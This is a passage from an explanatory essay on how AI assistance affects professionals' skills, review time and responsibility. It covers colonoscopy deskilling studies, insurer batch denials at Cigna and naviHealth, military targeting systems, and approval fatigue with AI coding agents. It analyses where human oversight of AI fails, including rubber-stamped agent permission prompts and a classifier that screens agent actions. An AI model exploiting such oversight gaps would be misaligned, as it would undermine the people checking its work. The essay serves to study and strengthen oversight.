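
The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got the software, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres see more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but the study had no data on inspection times.

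Another result from the study makes a change in the patients more plausible. With AI help, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone a few months earlier. Their own searching may have declined more than the software could make up for, fewer patients may have had adenomas, or the difference may be due to chance.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The highest starting rate at any centre, 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

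Even if the software did cause the fall, three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a loss of effort more than ability, and it might be quick to reverse.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how endoscopists perform after AI software is taken away. Their Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which endoscopists can record without waiting for a laboratory result.

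| Examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did reliably better or worse after using the software than before it. But the experienced endoscopists' results are compatible with a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure. The inexperienced endoscopists gained experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial could not detect a decline in finding very small polyps because it did not count them.

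Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, so any effect may wear off once the software is gone.

A Japanese study counts against that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a centre that installed the software in half its examination rooms. The researchers tracked detection over time in 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it. Unaided detection did not decline, even though AI was in use in the other rooms throughout. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved in their unaided work, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. However, three years is long enough for people to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a modest loss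 in this study too.

The Polish result is therefore a reason to run a better trial, and Budzyń and two of his co-authors have since described their own work as hypothesis-generating. In all three studies, the software only flags things for the endoscopist to look at. The endoscopist still steers the instrument, inspects the bowel and decides what to do next, so still practises most of the job. Someone who approves finished plans practises much less of their job, so the reassuring results from Norway and Japan may not apply to them.

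### Giving up sooner

Effort can drop much faster than skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

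| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect is exaggerated in the first experiment because of how the researchers excluded people. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone before anyone had AI. The gap in solving shrank to six points but remained statistically reliable, while the gap in skipping could have been due to chance.

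In the second experiment, how well people later worked without AI seemed to depend on how they had used it. The 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the later problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may be due to more determined people asking for hints.

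The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the test came straight afterwards, and the participants had little reason to care about fractions, so the experiments don't show that professionals lose skills over years. They do suggest how a reviewer could get worse without forgetting anything. Checking a plan properly means working through part of the problem alone, and someone used to instant answers may stop sooner.

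### Lost, never learned or no longer needed

"Deskilling" often covers three situations that have different consequences for oversight.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only to mean losing a skill one once had through disuse. The remedy is to start practising the skill again. The loss is fairly easy to detect because the person now fails tests they used to pass.

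Comparing people with their own earlier results cannot show that a trainee never learned a skill. Most of the evidence on such failures to learn comes from students and programmers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those without it, and were not reliably faster at the task.

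Records of practice outside the laboratory are harder to interpret than experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two elite competitions. These elite programmers may use AI to supplement their practice, while others use it to replace practice, but the records cannot prove that either habit caused the difference.

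The 13 interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior software developers, suggest another way learning can suffer. In 12 of them, the developers had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write code, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and system design, which may be a better use of a senior colleague's time. But most participants felt they were learning less deeply.

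Usage data from AI companies cannot establish what long use does to the skills of programmers, lawyers or accountants. Fan points out that the data record what people do with AI but don't measure what they could do without it.

In the third situation, nobody needs the skill any more. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some apparent deskilling is "skill reallocation". An endoscopist with reliable software might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that staff need when the software is absent or misleading.

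Losing a skill damages oversight only if the reviewer needs that skill to recognise a mistake. A doctor who forgets which menu contains the ultrasound order can still judge whether the patient needs an ultrasound, but one who is out of practice at taking histories may not notice that a questionnaire left out travel. History-taking could look just as obsolete as knowing the menus, because the platform's questions work well on most days.

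Review can still reduce errors after a reviewer has lost some of a needed skill. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a wrong-override rate of 2% cut the platform's errors from 50 to 39. If the catch rate fell by about a fifth, as detection did in Poland, it would be 47% and about 45 errors would remain. The reviewer would remove more errors than they added as long as the catch rate stayed above 38%.

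Someone who never learned the skill could start below that level, as the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did, at about 20%. Failure to learn is therefore the more serious problem for oversight. An expert who is out of practice can start practicing again, but if a whole generation trains on approving plans, a hospital may have nobody left to teach them anything else.

### Practising without the AI

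Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impractical, they should practise on a simulator. She thought the same applied to skills such as scheduling and diagnosis. Practice in recognising known faults would not be enough, because it does not teach people to deal with unknown ones or choose what to do about them.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Some of the cancer-care staff in Ehsan's study had already started similar practices on their own. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another ran a weekly contest in which colleagues predicted the software's plan before seeing it, with a coffee for the closest guess.

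None of this tests whether unaided practice preserves skill. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but their results conflict. In the Polish study, endoscopists still did 47% of examinations without the software after it was introduced. If the software did make them worse, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. In Japan, skill stayed stable or improved under a similar division of work. Feedback may matter more than the number of unaided cases. Bainbridge argued that people build this kind of knowledge only by acting and finding out whether their actions worked.

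Separate audits of unaided skill have firmer support, because results with AI can hide what a person can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people did better with AI help than they did later without it. Those who had asked for help also later solved fewer items per minute alone than those who had not (3.42 against 3.86), although they may already have been weaker.

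Practising without AI can leave patients worse off. In Norway, the software made no measurable difference to how many polyps experienced endoscopists found, but inexperienced ones found more with it. The people who most need to practise alone may therefore be those whose patients benefit most from the AI, which is a reason for them to practise on simulated or past cases. If a platform also plans the work, unaided practice has to start before the user sees the plan. Hiding the list of diagnoses but still showing the questionnaire's summary would give a doctor no practice in deciding what to ask.

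### AI as a tutor

AI can also build skill if learners still do the work themselves. Fan recounts a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17% compared with students who never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm on the exam.

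In other trials, AI went beyond preventing harm and improved people's skills. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, and this group then did better than the others on a supervised test without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, people who practised empathic communication and received AI comments on their attempts improved considerably. The clinical officers in Kenya who began to trigger fewer alerts were also getting comments on their own work.

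Trials with doctors in training are smaller. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 radiology residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with diagnostic software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, the first-year residents who used ChatGPT-4o and had discussions with teaching staff got the highest exam scores.

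Both trials measured exam results soon after the training. Neither tested whether residents could catch the mistakes of the software that had taught them, which is the skill they need to oversee it. Software can pass on its own gaps to the people it trains. A trainee who learned to take histories from the platform's questionnaire would have little reason to notice that it has no question about flights.

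## What happens to review when there is too little time?

Even a reviewer who has kept all their skills needs time to use them. Suppose a platform sends one person 300 proposals in an eight-hour shift. With no breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each. If a real check takes six minutes, the reviewer can check 80 proposals and has to approve the other 220 without examining them.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones they check. Fifteen of the 300 are wrong. If the 80 are chosen at random, they include about four of the fifteen, and the reviewer corrects two or three. Over the whole shift, the reviewer catches 16% of the wrong proposals, despite being as good at checking as before.

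The reviewer could instead spend 96 seconds on every proposal. That would correct more mistakes if a quick look catches more than 16% of them, which is plausible when the mistake is visible on the screen but doubtful when the reviewer has to open another record to find it. However, the reviewer would also see 285 correct proposals instead of 76, and could wrongly override some of them. If they wrongly override 2% of the correct proposals they see, skimming leaves fewer errors overall only if it catches more than about 44% of the mistakes.

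### When the platform orders the queue

The 80 proposals that get a real check are rarely chosen at random. The reviewer usually starts at the top of a list ordered by the platform. Many designers would put the proposals with the lowest confidence first, which works well if the wrong proposals tend to be the ones with low confidence.

| Order of the queue | Wrong proposals among the 80 checked | Corrected | Approved unexamined |
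|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 2.4 | 11 |
| Least confident first, and most errors are unsure ones | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Least confident first, but most errors are confident ones | 2 | 1.2 | 13 |

The first-column numbers in the last two rows are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the order of review. The same person, working at the same speed, corrects five times as many mistakes in the second row as in the third. If the platform were confident that the breathless woman had heart failure, her case would belong to the third row and sit near the bottom, among the cases nobody opens.

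The reviewer cannot tell from the queue which row applies to them. The proposals they check will include some mistakes either way, so they can find out what is at the bottom of the queue only by checking some of the proposals there.

### Approving in batches

Some software lets reviewers approve a group of proposals with one click. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes this at large American health insurers, where a system may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, scan the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. The system then records a name and a timestamp, as it would if they had opened every file. Knight wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, a company with an interest in the problem.

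Reviewing proposals in batches is sometimes reasonable, but it is better at finding a bad rule than at finding a single patient whom a good rule does not fit. If 50 proposals all apply one rule, a reviewer can check the rule and open five of the files at random. If the rule is wrong for ten of the 50 patients, there is about a 69% chance that the five files include at least one of them. If a mistake affects only one patient, the chance of finding it is 10%.

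### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of batch approval is PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated it together, using internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim does not match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to one of the company's doctors.

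Former staff said that Cigna's doctors signed denials in groups without seeing the patients' files, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds. In two months of 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending six minutes on each claim would have taken 30,000 hours, or more than 90 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would have been about six years' work at six minutes each.

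Cigna documented these reviews with a signed denial letter for the patient and a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each doctor had closed.

Nobody at Cigna opened the files because a proper review cost too much for small claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list of procedures denied this way. It expected about 17,800 more denials a year and a saving of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which was less than a proper review would have cost.

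Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews happen after the patient has had the test, so they do not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but said that the list included only claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one would mean hiring many more doctors.

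Muney's defence has some merit, because if the list is right, a doctor who reads the file will usually reach the same answer and the six minutes are wasted. But the list contains no information about the individual patient. A $350 blood test confirmed that one man with persistent bone pain had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the claim, so more time does not guarantee a better answer.

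### A predicted discharge date

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages nursing-home stays for Medicare Advantage plans. Many older Americans get their public health insurance through these private plans. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million earlier patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the software for the health news site STAT in 2023, in a series that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces.

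A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnoses and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon. The software gives a number of days within minutes. The coordinator follows the patient's progress, collects the records and either approves more time or refers the case to a physician, and only a physician can deny more time.

Coordinators had far longer than 1.2 seconds. One had 27 patients when Ross and Herman visited, down from 40 not long before. In a 40-hour week, those caseloads allow 60 to 90 minutes per patient, including phone calls, meetings and paperwork. The coordinator said it was impossible to do all of it properly.

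The larger pressure came from the predicted date. In 2022, naviHealth's target for coordinators was to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the software's prediction, and it narrowed this to 1% for 2023. If the software predicts 17 days for each of a coordinator's 27 patients, or 459 days in total, the 1% target allows fewer than five extra days across all of them. One patient who catches pneumonia could use them all. Patients who leave early free up days for others, because the target applies to the total.

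Former staff told Ross and Herman that missing the target put their jobs at risk. They also said physicians overruled coordinators who had recommended a longer stay, including for patients still on intravenous antibiotics. When coordinators complained about one physician, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Several former employees still thought the software was useful and blamed how managers applied it.

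UnitedHealth says the target was one of several performance measures and never applied to an individual patient. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group states that physicians make every denial individually, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. It also states that coordinators use the software to help decide when to review a stay, but that their clinical judgement determines the final schedule.

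Both accounts therefore agree that, whatever the physicians do, the software influences when somebody asks whether the patient should leave. This is a form of workflow control, and a reviewer can judge the question independently even if the software raised it a week too early.

According to the filing, naviHealth has about 122 physicians and 2,000 coordinators, 1,500 of whom review continuing stays. The time a physician has for each case depends on how many cases the coordinators refer, so staff numbers alone are not enough to judge whether the review is real. If each of the 1,500 referred one patient a day, every physician would have about 12 cases and 39 minutes for each. With five referrals a day from each coordinator, the physician would have less than eight minutes per case.

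### The lawsuits in 2026

Customers have sued both insurers, and no court has yet decided whether either company's doctors did the review they promised.

In the Cigna case, the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors signed denials in batches and that Cigna's policies falsely promised that a medical director would make the decision. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let some plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly, Courthouse News reported. He dismissed their claims for the denied benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asked for a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected customers. Trial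 is set for 30 November 2027.

In February 2025, the judge in the UnitedHealth case in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining dispute is about a contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say the software made them.

*Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations, and of what its internal AI review board did. It can keep the source code and data private. Unlike the physicians' signatures, these records could show how much time and freedom the reviewers had. In *Order Amending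 Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

### Military targeting

Armed forces also use platforms that produce proposals faster than people used to. The American military's Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one screen and marks possible targets. In 2024, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that the display also marked friendly forces and places not to strike. A targeting officer told her that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

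Much of the time saved seems to have gone into higher output and smaller teams rather than longer checks. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of an American army corps that used Maven, reports that about 20 people could match a targeting unit that had needed some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Commanders and lawyers may examine a target again after it is signed off and before a strike. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that a person checks every step that involves AI. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but sets no minimum time for exercising it.

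Israel's army has used a system called Lavender to identify people as possible targets in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's investigation *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked about 37,000 as suspects. Early in the war, they said, officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence.

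According to the officers, the army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved general use of the list. This had the same weakness as other batch approvals, because the sample indicated that about one name in ten was wrong but not which ones. Confirming that the target was a man would catch only the mistakes that involved women.

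The Israeli army disputed this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the records of what analysts opened, and for how long, are secret.

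At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. At six minutes each, the list would take about 460 shifts, which 33 officers could complete in two weeks. Six minutes is probably much too short for deciding whether to kill somebody, but an army with thousands of intelligence staff could have spent that long on each name, so the length of the list did not force it into a 20-second check.

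### Approval prompts from AI agents

An office worker or programmer using an AI agent faces many smaller decisions. The agent requests approval to edit a file, run a command or send a message, and the user sees the proposed action and perhaps the agent's reasons. The agent stops until the user answers, so every careful check delays the user's own work, even though no manager sets a time limit for each request.

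In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the result of too little review time as approval fatigue, in which people keep answering prompts but stop paying close attention to them. Part of the cause is the volume of information. To judge one action properly, the user may need to know the agent's plan, earlier steps, tool choices and tool results, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

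Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and do not measure approvals. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of permission prompts. It introduced a mode in which a second AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky, so users see fewer prompts.

A 93% approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because most of the agent's actions may be fine. Another of the company's studies, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped approving each step so they could watch for trouble, which could be better oversight. The figures do not show how many of the agent's mistakes either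 group caught.

Reviewers' attention also fades as they work. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, by behavioralengineer, cites research showing that people who monitor for rare signals get worse at it within about 15 minutes, or within five if the task is demanding. A reviewer with 300 proposals to get through in an eight-hour shift would reach only about the ninth in 15 minutes. Professionals may last longer, because reading proposals is usually less monotonous than these laboratory tasks, but few would stay alert for the whole shift.

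Adding a second reviewer may not help much. The same essay describes an experiment in which pairs of people who received no individual feedback noticed fewer of an automated system's failures than people working alone, apparently because each relied on the other.

### What can be undone

A hurried approval does less harm if somebody can reverse it. Patients can appeal insurance denials, and those who do often win. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing homes. According to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for nursing-home clinicians, the 19 insurers in the report denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

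For every 1,000 requests, insurers denied 120. People appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21, or 95%. Nobody contested the other 98. Insurers therefore reversed at least 17% of all their denials. The 95% success rate does not show that nearly all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some may have sent in missing records.

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of customers appeal, according to the law firm AGG. Even if nine in ten appeals succeeded, that rate might not hold for the denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general's figures do not measure nH Predict's error rate either. DistilINFO reports that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials in the inspector general's study, but these were decisions about admission, and UnitedHealth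 says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission decisions in May 2023.

A successful appeal can also come too late. Ross and Herman describe an 85-year-old woman with a broken shoulder, for whom nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, which also used naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. A judge ruled in her favour more than a year later, by which time she had spent her life savings. Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so most denials caused by a mistake in the PxDx list would stand.

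A strike on the wrong person cannot be appealed. Any correction has to happen beforehand, so a 20-second check of a target matters more than a 20-second check of a blood-test claim.

Some of an agent's actions are easier to undo than others. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so someone can review the change later, when there is time. But nobody can fully take back a sent email or a leaked customer list, or fully recover a deleted database that had no backup. An agent that asks permission for all of these actions in the same small dialog box encourages the user to answer every request in the same way.

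### Pressure from events and pressure from targets

Sometimes the situation itself limits the time for review. A patient with sepsis gets worse while the doctor reads, a missile launcher drives away, and a company whose website is under attack cannot wait until morning. More staff may help a little, but someone still has to decide within minutes. In these cases, a quick decision on partial evidence can be the best one available, and a platform that saves two minutes of gathering information may give the reviewer more time to think.

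Other shortages of time come from how many people an organisation employs and what it rewards. A blood test that a patient had weeks ago does not require a decision in 1.2 seconds. Managers chose the 1% allowance for naviHealth's predicted discharge date, although the date looked like an outside deadline because a nursing-home stay does have to end and each extra day costs money. The 2026 letter in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* makes a similar distinction. Insurers told Senate investigators that people made all the final denials, while the investigators documented ways in which staff may have been pressured to follow the software's recommendations.

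The two kinds of pressure often occur together, and one can be mistaken for the other. Israel's army was fighting a war, and some of its targets could move at any moment. But one of Abraham's sources also described superiors shouting at them to bring more targets, which is a demand for output. A hospital can likewise call its night shift an emergency when the real problem is that it has halved the number of doctors.

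When reviewers have too little time, one can ask whether hiring more of them would have given each case more time, and what that would have cost. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024, and DistilINFO puts the denials at about 4.1 million. Giving every denial six minutes would take 410,000 hours a year, or about 205 full-time reviewers nationwide. An hour each would take about 2,050 reviewers, fewer than the 2,300 clinicians naviHealth already employs.

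## When can a professional fairly be held responsible?

A reviewer with 96 seconds per case still signs every approval. If the breathless woman in the third clinic dies of a clot in the lung, her record will name the doctor who approved a plan for heart failure, but probably not who wrote the questionnaire or set the length of the appointment. Whether it is fair to blame the doctor depends on how much control the doctor had, and being able to click "approve" or "reject" is weak evidence of control.

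### What counts as control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in control of, and responsible for, decisions to kill, but nobody had a detailed account of what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) and meant it to cover other machines too, such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for example if their only job is to press a button when a light comes on.

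Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition is tracking. The system, meaning the people and the software together, has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One test is whether the system would behave differently if a relevant fact changed. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

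Their second condition is tracing. At least one person who designed, deployed or used the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person may have made the important choice long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before entering the cockpit whether the aircraft's systems will allow a safe response in an emergency. If the designers made that check impossible, the responsibility traces back to them.

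A responsibility gap can open when nobody both understands a weapon's limits and expects to answer for its use. Programmers may know the limits but assume that commanders will decide when the weapon is safe to use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets conditions for the individual overseer rather than for the whole system. The last column shows how they apply to the doctor in the third clinic.

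| Condition | What the overseer needs | The breathless woman's doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would reduce the risk | Yes, the doctor can order a clot test |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | No, the screen shows neither the clot nor the flight |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Probably, unless exhausted |
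| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with no aim that defeats it | Yes, unless the hospital mainly rewards speed |

In this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and anyone who meets all four is an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, as causal power, but they do count options that are merely unattractive.

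Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A doctor can acquire some of the knowledge alone, but time and authority mostly come from the employer.

### Rejecting a plan without seeing the alternatives

Applied to the breathless woman, the tracking test compares her case with the long flight and sore calf to the same case without them. If the questionnaire covers neither, the platform proposes the same heart-failure plan both times. Her doctor has a strong reason to care about the difference, because a clot can kill her, but that reason affects the plan only if the doctor asks her about the flight and the calf in person.

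The tracing condition fails much as it does for the programmers and commanders. The doctor expects to answer for the decision but does not know what the questionnaire leaves out. Its designer does know, but assumes that a doctor will ask about whatever is missing.

Suppose the questionnaire did ask, and the platform put the chance of a clot at 4%, but its designers had set it to hide any diagnosis below 5%. The doctor sees heart failure and chronic lung disease, with no sign of a third possibility. The doctor can still click "reject", but would have to object to a plan that fits everything on the screen. "Reject" is close to a pseudo-option if it only sends the case back to the platform, which draws up the same plan from the same answers. A physician quoted in the title of the interview study *Many roads lead to Rome* complained that the AI "only shows me one road".

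However, the woman is in the room, and the doctor can ask in less than a minute whether she has travelled or has pain in her legs. Doctors learn to ask breathless patients these questions long before they use any platform. Taken literally, the requirement that an overseer have enough knowledge would excuse a doctor who never tried to find anything out. The tracing condition avoids this problem because it lets us ask why the doctor did not know.

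If the hospital's training explained that the questionnaire doesn't ask about travel and the doctor skipped the training, the doctor is responsible for not knowing. If the maker told the hospital and the hospital told nobody, most of the responsibility belongs to the hospital. If the maker never checked what its questionnaire missed, much of it belongs to the maker. These shares can overlap, since Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk. An insurance reviewer who sees only a summary, and can't question the patient or open the file, has a much better excuse than the doctor.

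### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was nearest to it before anyone has asked these questions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

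One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling-water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that started it.

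Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft, put the plane into a stall. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The rules did not cover a failure in the handover itself, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could be at fault.

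American regulations make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even as autopilots have taken over more of the flying. The approve button in the third clinic creates a similar mismatch, because the doctor keeps the same formal authority while the platform takes over the work.

Elish's theory does not fit every accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the blame went mainly to the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months establishing the cause by the time the story became public. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and they could see that something was wrong. Elish's article is about press coverage and public perception, and a handful of famous accidents cannot show how often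 courts blame operators unfairly.

In at least one case, though, prosecutors charged only the person nearest to the accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

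### A false alarm in the thyroid

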